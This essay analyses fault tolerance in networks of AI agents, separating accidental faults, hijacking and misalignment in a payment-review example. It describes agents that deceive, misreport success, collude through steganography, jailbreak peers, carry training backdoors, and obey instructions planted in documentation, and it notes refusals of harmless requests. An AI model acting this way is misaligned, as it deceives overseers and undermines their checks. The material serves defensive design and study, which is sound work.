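# Accidental Faults, Hijacked Agents and Misaligned Agents as Separate Threats to Agent Networks

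## How a network is built to survive failed members

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little step-by-step direction from a person. An agent network is a group of agents that exchange messages, share tools or memory, or decide jointly. Designers often give a network more agents than the task needs so that it keeps working when some fail. An agent may fail because something broke, because an outsider took it over, or because it pursues a goal its operators did not intend. The mathematics of surviving failed members comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by sending messages, and is older than AI agents. It describes how a failed member behaves but not why it failed.

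For example, seven agents, A to G, might review changes to a company's payment system. When an engineer submits a change, each agent reads the code, runs tests and sends the other six a vote to approve or reject. One agent at a time acts as coordinator and proposes an outcome for the others to confirm. A deployment server then releases the change or discards it.

### Faults, and what the network must guarantee

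Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or disturbance, such as a damaged file that gives agent C yesterday's test results. An error is the wrong internal state that follows, in this case C's record that all of today's tests passed. A failure is wrong behaviour that reaches the outside, such as C's vote to approve a change it should have rejected. The terms depend on the level of description. C's failure is a fault within the network, which has to keep that fault from making the whole system fail.

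Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), counts a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. That definition is harder to apply to a reviewer whose job is to judge well than to a disk, so a narrower term is also useful. An agent is protocol-compliant, or honest for short, if it follows every rule on identity, messages and voting, whether or not its vote is right.

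*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) ranks faults by how destructive they are. In a crash fault, a member stops and sends nothing more, as when C runs out of memory after its tests and before its vote. In an omission fault, a member follows the rules, but some of its messages never leave or never arrive. For example, C's vote might reach A, B and D but get lost on the way to E. In a Byzantine fault, a member may do anything. C might send "approve" to A and B, "reject" to D and E, and nothing to F and G. Each class includes the milder ones, so a protocol that survives Byzantine faults also survives the same number of crashes.

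The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city, some of them traitors, trying to agree by messenger on whether to attack. Byzantine behaviour can also be accidental. *Byzantine Agreement*, a set of lecture slides (Blanton, 2026), lists a bad bit in memory and an ordinary program bug as possible causes alongside a malicious process.

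A protocol must provide both safety and liveness. Safety means that the network never makes a wrong decision, and liveness means that it eventually makes a decision. A network that never approves anything is therefore safe but not live. A decision counts as wrong only if two honest agents record different outcomes for the same change, or if the outcome contradicts a unanimous vote. This definition does not cover the quality of the payment code. Lamport and colleagues also wanted a guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they declined to formalise it because they would have had to define exactly what a bad plan is.

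### Crashes: 2f + 1 members

The fault bound, written f (or t or m in some older literature), is the largest number of faulty members for which a protocol's guarantee holds. The number of members needed for a given f depends on timing, because other members can't tell a dead agent from a slow one. If D has heard nothing from C for two minutes, C may have crashed or may still be doing a long test run.

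Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that if message delay has no limit, every deterministic consensus protocol might run forever, even with only one faulty process. Dwork and colleagues therefore studied partial synchrony, a middle case in which either a limit on delay exists but nobody knows its value, or the limit is known but begins to hold only at some unknown time. Safety must hold however late messages arrive, but liveness is required only once delays stay within the limit.

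A network needs 2f + 1 members to survive up to f crashes. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) derives this number. The network must be able to act without replies from f members, since those f may have crashed. But they may only be slow, in which case up to f of the members that did take part could still crash afterwards. At least f + 1 members must therefore take part in every decision, so that at least one survives and has a record of it. Adding the f members that may not reply gives 2f + 1.

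A network of seven agents can tolerate three crashes (f = 3) and needs a quorum of four matching votes before it acts. Suppose A, B, C and D approve a change, and then A, B and C crash. The remaining four agents can still form a quorum, which includes D and its record of the approval. Any two groups of four among seven agents share at least one member, so a new coordinator that consults four agents always finds any earlier decision.

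Six agents could not survive three crashes. A, B and C would have to be able to decide alone in case D, E and F had crashed, and vice versa. Suppose instead that all six are running, but messages between the two halves are slow. If A, B and C favour approval and D, E and F favour rejection, each half decides alone and the company has two contradictory records. Dwork and colleagues prove the lower bound this way.

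The requirement would drop to f + 1 if members could always tell that another had stopped, because one working member would be left after f failures, and one is enough. Schneider calls such members fail-stop, meaning that they halt in a way others can detect and that everything they output before halting is correct. When an agent relies on a slow model service, other members can rarely be sure whether it has stopped or is just slow.

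### Lying members: 3f + 1

In a crash-tolerant network, the member shared by two majorities protects the network because it truthfully reports what it has seen. Cheng (2021) notes in lecture slides that once members may lie, the shared member may be the bad one, and it can give each majority a different story. With seven agents and a quorum of four, a single liar, D, can cause conflicting decisions. D sends "approve" to A, B and C, who count four approvals including their own, and "reject" to E, F and G, who count four rejections including their own. Both groups reach a quorum for opposite decisions, so safety fails even though every honest agent followed the rules.

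Castro and Liskov (1999) derive the larger size in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. With n members, the network must again be able to act after hearing from n − f of them. The f silent members may all be honest, so f of the answers received may be false. The remaining n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f false ones. This requires n > 3f, so the smallest network has 3f + 1 members.

A network of seven agents can survive two Byzantine members if each decision requires a quorum of five votes. Any two groups of five drawn from the seven share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two of those three are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest agent never votes both to approve and to reject in the same round, so the network cannot collect five votes for each outcome.

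Five is also the only quorum size that works for seven agents and f = 2. With a quorum size of four, two quorums may share only one member, which could be lying. With six, the two faulty members can block every decision by staying silent, because only five others remain. Safety sets a minimum quorum size and liveness sets a maximum, and at n = 3f + 1 the two are equal.

Castro and Liskov's protocol uses this quorum twice. Fitted to the payment example, it runs like this:

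1. The coordinator gives the proposed outcome a sequence number and sends it to the other six agents.
2. Each agent that accepts the proposal announces so to all the others. An agent treats the proposal as prepared once it holds the coordinator's message and matching announcements from four other agents, which makes five members in all.
3. Each prepared agent sends a commit message. An agent acts once it has five matching commits, its own included.
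4. The deployment server waits for three identical reports of the outcome. Since at most two agents lie, at least one report comes from an honest agent.

The second step prevents two conflicting proposals from both being accepted under one coordinator. The third ensures that the result still holds after a change of coordinator. The overhead can be small. Castro and Liskov built a replicated file service this way and found it only 3% slower than the ordinary unreplicated one.

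Agreement does not guarantee a sound verdict. Dwork and colleagues require that if all members start with the same value, the honest ones decide on that value. But their conditions permit either outcome if four honest agents favour rejection and one favours approval. Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote over the generals' opinions, and argue that a few traitors can then swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad".

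That reassurance does not apply as well to payment review. Suppose three of five honest agents notice that a change charges some customers twice, and two miss it. Two liars add their approvals, the vote is four to three in favor, and the faulty code goes live. To guard against this, the payment team can add a rule on top of the protocol that the server accepts an approval only with five approving reviews attached, and treats everything else as a rejection once a deadline passes. Five approvals then include at least three from honest agents. However, two silent liars and one overcautious honest agent can hold up a good change.

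### Signatures, timing and a trusted counter

The number 3f + 1 holds under partial synchrony, and stronger assumptions can lower it. In the original Byzantine generals result, Lamport and colleagues assumed that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members can detect a missing message, which in practice requires a known time limit. Even under these assumptions, three members cannot tolerate one liar unless messages are signed. Suppose A coordinates, B receives "approve" from A, and C tells B that A said "reject". Either C is lying about A, or A sent different orders to B and C, and B sees the same two messages in both cases. B must obey A if A is honest, so B has to approve. By the same reasoning, C must obey the order it received, so a lying A can make B approve and C reject.

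The general solution for unsigned messages requires a lot of communication. Each agent relays what it heard, then what others said they heard, for f + 1 rounds. With seven agents and two liars (f = 2), distributing one agent's vote takes 120 messages in the last round alone.

Signatures remove the ambiguity. If A signs "approve" to B and "reject" to C, then B and C exchange the two messages and both see A's signature on contradictory orders. They know that A is faulty and apply the same default. With unforgeable signatures and a known time limit, Lamport and colleagues obtain agreement among the honest members for any number of traitors. (They remark that the problem is empty unless at least two honest members remain.)

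Signatures reduce the number of members a network needs when message delays are known, but Dwork and colleagues prove that they do not under partial synchrony, where delays are uncertain. In a network of six agents, for example, two agents, C and D, are liars. A and B favour approval, E and F favour rejection, and messages between the two pairs are slow. A and B must be able to decide with only C and D, in case E and F are dead, and E and F must be able to do the same. C and D can sign approvals for A and B and rejections for E and F without forging anything. The conflicting signatures prove that C and D lied, but the honest agents receive this evidence only after both pairs have acted.

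Castro and Liskov point out that an attacker can exploit a time limit by slowing honest members down until the rest tag them as faulty and exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of a member. Their protocol therefore relies on timing only for liveness.

If every agent sends its vote to one trusted counting program, no agent can show different votes to different members, and the agents do not need to agree among themselves. For this case, Schneider takes the majority output as the result and gives 2f + 1 as the number of agents needed to tolerate f faulty ones. Among seven agents, four can outvote three liars if all four receive the same change and judge it correctly. If one of the four makes an honest mistake, the wrong vote wins four to three. The counter is also a weak point, since Schneider observes that a single faulty counter can stop the system from producing the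 correct output. The payment company would have to protect this small program very well, but that may still be easier than protecting seven agents.

The table shows how many faulty members the payment network's seven agents can survive while keeping both safety and liveness. The numbers are calculated from the minimum sizes in Dwork and colleagues, except in the last row, which uses Schneider's.

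| Setting | Crash faults | Byzantine faults, signed messages | Byzantine faults, unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit on delays | any number | any number | 2 |
| Partial synchrony | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| No limit on delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted counter, all correct agents vote alike | 6 | 3 | 3 |

### Where the fault bound comes from

All of these guarantees hold only if at most f members fail. Schneider adds that a system may keep working after more failures, but nothing guarantees it. The theorems do not restrict which members fail, when they fail or whether they act together. Lamport and colleagues let traitors do "anything they wish", and in the signed version they let one traitor forge another's signature, expressly so that traitors can collude. Castro and Liskov assume an adversary that coordinates the faulty members and delays messages to do the most damage. In the seven-agent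 network, any two quorums of five share at least three members, so two liars cannot fill the overlap even if they plan every message together.

Independence matters when a designer argues that no more than two of seven agents are likely to be faulty at once. The Byzantine theorems themselves do not assume it. According to Schneider, engineers typically choose the bound from statistics on component reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1% chance of being faulty during a given review. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more of the seven are faulty at once is about 1 in 29,000. If the same 1% comes from a single cause that strikes all seven together, the chance is 1 in 100. The protocol, its proof and the reliability of each individual agent are the same in both cases.

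Castro and Liskov allow for a powerful adversary but explicitly assume that nodes fail independently, and they say that under malicious attack it takes deliberate work to make this assumption true. They suggest that each node run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, with its own root password and its own administrator. Seven payment reviewers that run the same model with the same instructions under one administrator's account meet none of these conditions. A designer can still configure Castro and Liskov's protocol for f = 2, but the 1-in-29,000 calculation does not support that choice.

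## Three causes of failure and why the cause matters

The seven payment reviewers can fail one at a time or all at once, depending on the cause. An accidental fault is a failure that nobody intended and that serves no goal, such as a crash or a mistaken answer. A hijacked agent is one that an outside attacker steers through its inputs, memory, tools or credentials. A misaligned agent pursues a goal its operators did not intend, without an attacker steering it.

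Any of the three causes can produce the same wrong vote. Suppose an engineer submits a change that charges some customers twice, and agent C sends the other six agents a signed "approve" with the note "all tests passed". This could be an accidental fault, in which a damaged file gave C yesterday's test results and C reported them honestly. C could also have been hijacked. Perhaps the change brings in a new software library, and an attacker has added a line to the library's documentation telling reviewers to skip the billing tests and report a pass. C reads the line during its review and obeys it. Or C could be misaligned. If its developers rewarded it in training for changes that went live quickly, it may have learned to get changes approved even when they are wrong, so it finds the double charge and leaves it out of its review.

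The other six agents receive the same validly signed message in each case, so they cannot tell from the vote why C cast it.

If C looks for problems but misses the double charge, that is an epistemic fault, meaning a wrong judgment by an agent that follows the protocol. The miss counts as accidental, and would be misalignment only if it were part of a pattern that served one of C's goals.

### Where the threats sit among known faults

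Computer scientists were classifying the causes of failure long before anyone built agents like these. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), wanted one vocabulary for two research communities, one that had concentrated on breakdowns and mistakes and one that studied attacks. They sort faults by eight viewpoints, each with two values:

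- the fault arises during development or during use
- it lies inside the system or comes from outside
- nature causes it, or a human does
- it affects hardware or software
- the person responsible meant harm or did not
- that person acted deliberately or by mistake
- a competent person had an accident, or someone lacked the competence for the job
- the fault is permanent or temporary

Eight two-way choices would give 256 combinations, but many make no sense. For example, cosmic radiation that flips a bit in C's memory has no objective. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations and allow that there may be more.

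The distinction between internal and external faults matters most for hijacking. An external fault can harm a system only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that enables such harm. In C's case, the external fault is the attacker's line in the documentation, and the vulnerability is that C does not reliably separate the text it reviews from the instructions it should follow. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, identifies this weakness in its threat catalogue *Agentic AI* (2025) as the one that lets attackers redirect an agent's goals. A hijacking therefore needs two faults, and the payment company introduced one of them when it deployed C.

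A vulnerability can be the result of a deliberate choice. The payment team might know that outside documentation is risky and still let the agents read it because it improves their reviews. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a deliberate, non-malicious fault, which usually comes from a trade-off over performance, convenience or cost. If the team instead gave the job to a model that cannot judge payment code, the fault would be one of incompetence, a category that Avižienis and colleagues apply to organisations as well as individuals.

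A fault can also go unnoticed while it is dormant, meaning that it has not yet caused an error. The input that triggers it is called its activation pattern. According to Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a software security company, a deployment error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 left one server running dormant code from 2003. The system made unplanned trades that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. There was no attacker, and every trade was technically valid and authorised.

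Accidental faults fall under many of the 31 combinations, from hardware decay to wrong settings. Hijacking is clearly an external, malicious fault that occurs during use. Misalignment is harder to place. Nobody who trained C meant harm, so its unwanted goal is an internal, non-malicious development fault, which may stay dormant until a suitable change activates it. Yet once C acts on that goal, it resembles what the 2004 taxonomy calls an intruder, an entity that tries to exceed its authority, such as a corrupt insider or malicious software. The difficulty arises because Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a fault is malicious by the objective of the human behind it, so a program with a harmful goal that no human chose falls into the same class as an ordinary bug. They did expect such surprises, and suggested that future challenges might take the form of "emergent properties" like those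 of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Five questions about a failed agent

The table compares the threats on the points that decide how well a network can survive them.

| Question | Accidental fault | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the moment? | Nobody | The attacker | The agent, or whatever situation brings out its goal |
| How many members fail together? | Usually one, unless several share the broken part | Every member that the same attack can reach and fool | Possibly every copy of the same model |
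| Does the behaviour serve a goal? | No | Yes, the attacker's | Yes, the agent's own |
| Does it adapt to defences? | No | Yes, as the attacker learns about them | Possibly, if the agent can recognise them |
| Does a restart end it? | Often, if the cause was temporary | Only if it also removes the attacker's way in | Usually not, because the trained model stays the same |

Several of these answers depend on details of the network. Accidents can strike all seven agents at once if they read test results from the same corrupted database. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause related faults. Related faults usually produce similar errors, which lead to common-mode failures, in which several agents fail together. Accidents differ from the other threats here because nobody is looking for the shared database, whereas an attacker who finds it has a reason to use it.

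Whether a restart helps also depends on the cause. Restarting C clears a memory shortage but not a bug that the same input triggers every time. If C obeyed a planted instruction that existed only in its working context, a restart removes the instruction, at least until C opens the same documentation again. If C saved the instruction to long-term memory or the attacker stole C's credentials, a restart alone doesn't help. A misaligned goal that training produced will remain after a restart, but one that developed from a long conversation or a badly worded task might not, so a restart is worth trying even for misalignment.

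### The case for ignoring cause

A protocol designer could object that the cause of a failure doesn't matter. A Byzantine member may do anything, so Castro and Liskov's guarantee covers broken, hijacked and misaligned agents, along with any cause nobody has thought of yet, and the designer needs one mechanism instead of three.

A defence that ignores the cause of a failure also looks attractive because it avoids guessing at causes, which can be hard to establish. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which implies that engineers infer causes and may infer them wrongly. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can coordinate in ways that look the same as harmless interaction, even to an observer who sees every message.

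I think the objection succeeds for a protocol that is already running.

The seven agents count votes the same way whatever C's reason for lying, but the procedure's guarantee holds only if at most two of them are faulty. The Byzantine model allows members to fail in any way, but still requires a limit on how many fail.

Avižienis and colleagues have names for these two assumptions. A design lacks failure mode coverage if failed components behave in ways the designer did not assume. It lacks failure independence coverage if components fail together when the designer assumed they would fail separately. Assuming Byzantine faults improves failure mode coverage, but it also requires more redundancy and more complex mechanisms, which Avižienis and colleagues warn can make the system less dependable overall. It does not improve failure independence coverage, for which the cause of the failures matters.

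The payment company can estimate the risk of accidental faults from its own logs. Suppose each agent is faulty in 1% of reviews, and a tenth of those faults come from a shared cause that affects all seven agents, such as the corrupted test database. The chance that three or more agents are faulty in the same review, which is more than the network can survive, is then about 1 in 1,000. That is roughly thirty times the chance if all faults were independent. The company can still use this estimate, and can improve it by counting how often the database goes wrong.

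Logs are a much poorer guide to hijacking, because the attacker chooses which review to attack and needs only one. Suppose the company runs 10,000 reviews a year and an attacker hijacks all seven agents in one of them, the review of the attacker's own code. Each agent's record shows a single fault in 10,000 reviews. A designer who treats those faults as independent would put the chance of three or more agents failing in the same review at about 1 in 29 billion.

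Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that engineers considered it unfeasible, or not meaningful, to evaluate security against intentional faults, because no widely accepted probability theory existed for them. The paper adds that this kind of limitation is why the specifications of some fault-tolerant systems simply list the types and numbers of faults to tolerate. Such a bound is a decision about which faults to prepare for, and the designer still has to justify it.

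Misaligned agents can also have clean records because the situation that brings out their goal has not come up yet. If C favours quick approval only when a deadline is close and nobody is checking, a month of closely watched test reviews will not reveal it. If the other six agents run the same model, they may share C's goal, and one urgent change could bring it out in all seven.

Seven agents under partial synchrony can tolerate at most two faults, so choosing a larger fault bound does not solve this. A designer who claims f = 2 therefore needs to argue separately that accidents rarely coincide, that one attack cannot reach three agents, and that three agents do not share an unwanted goal.

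### Cases that cross the lines

#### A backdoor planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model during training and that a particular input triggers. Avižienis and colleagues classed the equivalent in conventional software as malicious logic faults, which include Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors. Such a fault is inside the system, as a bug is, but someone put it there to do harm.

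Suppose the payment company builds its reviewers on a freely available model, and the model's publisher has secretly trained it to approve any change that contains a certain comment. The company's seven reviewers are sound until someone submits a change with that comment. From then on the attacker is steering them, so they count as hijacked. If the publisher had instead trained the model to start approving faulty changes after a certain date, no one would need to steer the reviewers. They would meet the definition of misalignment used here, even though a malicious publisher gave them the goal.

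Either way, the backdoor combines the worst entries in the table. An attacker can choose in advance when it activates, every copy of the model carries it, and restarting the model loads it again.

Backdoors could also help agents to collude. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe two backdoored agents whose posts on a shared message board look innocent to an overseer. The agents use steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary content, to plan how to deceive a human user. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe an open-source model with this ability built into its weights, which lets agents that run the model coordinate secretly. Both examples are hypothetical, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they want to anticipate threats that are possible in principle but not yet common in practice.

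#### A misaligned agent that hijacks a peer

One failed agent can also cause others to fail. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of agents with slightly wrong training objectives that use jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to drop its restrictions) against a verifier (an agent that checks other agents' work). In the payment network, a misaligned D that favours quick approval might write review comments that persuade E and F to ignore their instructions and approve as well. E and F would then be hijacked, although their attacker is inside the network. This still fits the definition of hijacking if "outside" means outside the hijacked agent. Avižienis and colleagues draw the boundary in the same way, treating one component's failure as an external fault for the next component it reaches.

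This case exceeds the fault bound, because one faulty agent has become three and the network can tolerate only two. The usual Byzantine analysis assumes that a lie may mislead an honest member but won't make that member start lying. A message in ordinary language can do that to an AI agent. This is one good reason to agree with Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that autonomous agents, especially those that communicate in free-form language, fall outside the threat models of classical Byzantine fault tolerance. It also complicates repair, since engineers who reset E and F but leave D in place may soon have to reset them again.

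An agent can mislead a peer without hijacking it. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also describe an agent that overstates its success to a verifier so that nobody reverses its work. The verifier still tries to do its job, but the false information leads it to the wrong conclusion. It needs no repair once the other agent stops lying.

#### Misuse by the operator

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group it called GTG-1002 used Claude agents to break into other organisations' systems. The agents pursued their operators' goal, nobody had hijacked them, and their actions did not result from a malfunction, so this kind of operator misuse fits none of the three definitions.

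The case fits the hijacking category if the definition of an operator changes. Anthropic supplied the model and did not want anyone to use it this way, and the group got past the model's safeguards partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. To Anthropic, this looks a lot like hijacking because outsiders steered its model with deceptive inputs, but the agents worked as the group intended. We have to decide whose intentions count before we can classify a failure by its cause.

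On a smaller scale, a manager at a payment company who controls the seven reviewing agents might instruct them all to approve a change that diverts money to the manager's account. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as an intrusion attempt, since their term covers operators and administrators who exceed their rights. Voting offers no protection, because all seven agents would obey the same instruction from someone entitled to instruct them. The company would have to restrict the manager, for instance by requiring a second person to sign off on new instructions.

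### How published taxonomies draw the lines

Security organisations often sort threats to agents in other ways, and the label "rogue agent" causes the most confusion. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which launched OWASP's list of the ten main risks to agents, has separate entries for goal hijacking and rogue agents. Its example of hijacking is hidden prompts that make assistants leak data, and it describes the rogue agent entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* merges hijacking with misalignment by summarising the rogue agent entry as "compromised or misaligned agents".

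However, OWASP does not use "rogue" consistently. A version of its threat catalogue from the same month defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised and has a separate entry for misaligned behaviour, which covers strategies that agents develop "without direct malicious input". So "rogue" refers mainly to misalignment in the launch post and mainly to compromise in the catalogue. The misalignment entry also mixes the two causes. Its longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads, but the scenarios it lists involve no attacker. In one, an agent claims to have a vision impairment so that a human will solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out.

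Snyk also defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised, but deliberately focuses on what happens after an agent's behaviour starts to drift, whatever the cause. Its main example is an indexing agent that gradually reinterprets its job after reading a poisoned document, and its real-world comparison is the Knight Capital failure, which involved no attacker. Grouping these cases by behaviour makes sense for emergency containment, since an operator can cut off an agent's access without knowing the cause, but it is less useful for estimating how many other agents will fail next.

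Trend Micro, another security company, comes closer to classifying failures by cause in an older series on "rogue AI". It distinguishes malicious rogue AI, which somebody designs to attack, from accidental rogue AI. It also describes subverted rogue AI, which may result from poisoned training data or malicious prompts. But Trend Micro includes deception by the AI among the possible causes of accidental rogue AI, so that category appears to combine accidental faults with misalignment.

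Researchers have found gaps in these lists and proposed other ways to classify the threats. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt note that OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems covers deception by compromised or spoofed agents, but not strategic misreporting by agents that act within their valid roles. The guide therefore omits much of what a misaligned reviewer might do. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and classified threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the architecture tested. Their scheme is useful for tracing how an attack spreads, but it does not record causal sequences. They also found that most of the experiments they selected involved single agents, so there is less evidence on how several agents fail together than the length of the threat lists suggests.

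All of these approaches, including the division into three causes, work best when a particular agent has failed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that sometimes none has, because individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. Suppose each of seven payment reviewers may skip any test that it expects another reviewer to run. On a busy day all seven skip the refund tests and honestly approve a faulty change, which then goes live. The number of faulty agents is zero, because each did what its specification allowed, and the fault lies in the rule that the designers gave them.

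## Accidental faults: crashes, lost replies and wrong answers

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents with reliability problems as "failing incompetently", and contrasts them with agents that "fail competently" by strategically pursuing their own goals. (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-generating AI models that drive most agents.) Incompetent failures range from a crashed process to a mistaken approval that is fluent and well argued. The fault models of distributed computing fit the crash much better than the mistaken approval.

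### Crashes, omissions and answers that are simply wrong

A power cut on the machine that runs agent C causes a crash fault. If C's model service is only slow and C's vote misses the deadline, that is an omission fault, and C may be able to vote on the next change.

A refusal is also best treated as an omission. Language models sometimes decline harmless requests that look dangerous, so C might respond to a change in the fraud-detection code by saying that it cannot help. The other agents receive this reply, but it contains no vote that the software can count.

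A reply in the wrong format can also make a multi-agent system fail. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, analyzes errors in AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a team by listing agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model from the Qwen family, formatting errors caused 52.89% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 57.44% on a set of mathematics problems. This case was an outlier, so the figures don't indicate how common the problem is.

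Larger models seem to make fewer errors of this kind. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) reports 1,980 tests of how reliably agents use tools. The main obstacle was failure to start the tool correctly. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had an 89% rate of such errors, while a 32-billion-parameter version and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made none.

An omission can become a Byzantine fault if the software around an agent handles it carelessly. Suppose C sends "approve" to A, B and D, then loses its connection, and the software restarts the review from scratch. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second review may end in "reject", which C sends to E, F and G. C has then sent conflicting votes without intending to deceive anyone. The software can prevent this by saving C's first vote before sending it and resending only that vote.

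If C honestly misses a double charge and approves the change, the fault technically falls under the Byzantine model. It is not a crash or an omission, because C's vote still arrives on time and in the right format. But C has done much less harm than the Byzantine model allows for. It gave everyone the same answer, is not coordinating with anyone, and did not choose when to fail. A designer who treats every possible misjudgment as Byzantine is adding protection against lying, which this kind of fault does not involve.

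### Honest agents can agree on a bad decision

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), a preprint from July 2026, proposes a separate fault model for such mistakes. He and Yu both belong to OpenKedge, a project on controlling the changes that AI agents make to live infrastructure, and they present the paper as part of its research. That is a reason for some caution about how widely the model applies, but the proofs are short enough for a reader to check.

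He and Yu call any wrong judgment by an honest agent an "epistemic fault", whether the agent approves a bad change, rejects a good one or abstains when the network needs its vote.

Epistemic faults are coherent when several members converge on the same wrong judgment, which can let bad code go live. For example, five reviewers might all approve the change that charges customers twice. Epistemic faults are dispersive when the errors do not concentrate enough support on one wrong outcome. One reviewer of a good change might object to an imaginary bug, another might abstain and a third might run out of time. Dispersive faults mostly delay good code. He and Yu count timeouts among them, so their category overlaps with omissions.

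Their first theorem states that agreement does not imply a valid decision. The proof constructs an example, which in the payment network runs as follows:

1. An engineer submits a change that is wrong. None of the seven agents is Byzantine.
2. Five agents each sign one approval, for the same version of the code and the same evidence. The other two abstain.
3. All the signatures are valid, nobody has voted twice, and five approvals make a quorum.
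4. A consensus protocol that accepts any well-formed quorum therefore approves the change, and every agent records the same decision.

The company charges its customers twice even though agreement and liveness both hold. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. The result is not very surprising, since the classical theorems don't guarantee a sound verdict.

A second theorem matters more in practice. It applies to any rule that depends only on who voted and how they voted. Any set of votes that passes under such a rule could accompany a good change or a bad one, and the rule would approve both. Raising the quorum from five to seven doesn't help if all seven agents can be wrong together.

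He and Yu conclude that the network needs something besides the votes, such as a deterministic check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the change is valid, or a justified limit on how many honest agents will approve the same bad change. The payment team could make a test purchase and confirm that the customer pays only once. Such a check is probably more useful than several extra reviewers, but many properties of a change have no simple test.

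### Copies of one model share a minimum risk

A third theorem concerns networks that run many copies of the same model. Suppose the model has a blind spot that makes every copy approve the same bad change in 1 review out of 1,000. If there are enough copies to form a quorum by themselves, the bad change goes live each time, so the chance of a bad approval is at least 1 in 1,000.

A bad approval occurs whenever the shared failure does, so it is at least as likely as the shared failure. Using seventy copies instead of seven does not lower this minimum probability, even if the company also raises the quorum to fifty. The extra copies may still help with unrelated mistakes, such as one agent misreading a test result.

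This minimum applies only when the copies can fill a quorum alone. If four reviewers share a model and the quorum is five, a wrong answer that all four approve still needs a fifth approval, from a reviewer that runs a different model or one that lies.

### Three conditions on the quorum

To choose a quorum, a designer needs two numbers in addition to the number of members N and the number of Byzantine members f. The first, e, is a bound on false endorsements, meaning approvals of the same bad change by honest agents. The second, u, is a bound on unusable votes, meaning honest agents that fail to give a usable approval to a good change because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or send something unreadable. He and Yu then require a quorum q that meets three conditions:

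- **q > f + e.** A bad change can collect at most f approvals from liars and e from honest agents that are mistaken, so the quorum must be larger than their sum.
- **q > (N + f)/2.** Any two quorums then share at least one honest agent, which prevents two conflicting decisions.
- **q ≤ N − f − u.** A good change must still pass when all f liars stay silent and u honest votes are unusable.

The second condition does not contain e, because an honest agent that misjudges a change still votes only once and so cannot help create two conflicting quorums. Tolerating wrong answers therefore takes fewer agents than tolerating lies. With f = 1 and e = 2, a designer who counted the mistaken agents as Byzantine would need 3 × (1 + 2) + 1 = 10 agents. Under He and Yu's conditions, seven are enough if at most one honest vote is unusable.

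With seven agents, f = 1, u = 1 and e = 2, the first condition requires a quorum above three, the second requires more than four, and the third allows at most five, so only a quorum of five works. If e rises to four, the first condition requires at least six votes but the third still allows at most five, so no quorum works. The table gives these and a few other cases for seven agents, calculated from the same conditions.

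| Byzantine agents (f) | False endorsements (e) | Unusable votes (u) | Smallest quorum allowed | Largest quorum allowed | Quorum that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | none |

The last two rows show the payment network at its full Byzantine tolerance of f = 2, where every honest vote must be usable. A company that expects its reviewers to time out occasionally would have to accept f = 1 or add agents.

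Adding agents helps only if the new ones do not make the same mistakes as the existing ones. With f = 1, e = 4 and u = 1, adding an eighth reviewer makes a quorum of six possible, provided that e stays at four. If the eighth reviewer has the same blind spot as those four, e rises to five. The smallest allowed quorum is then seven and the largest is six, so no quorum size works. Each further reviewer with that blind spot raises both limits by one, so the smallest allowed quorum remains larger than the largest.

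### Measuring e and u

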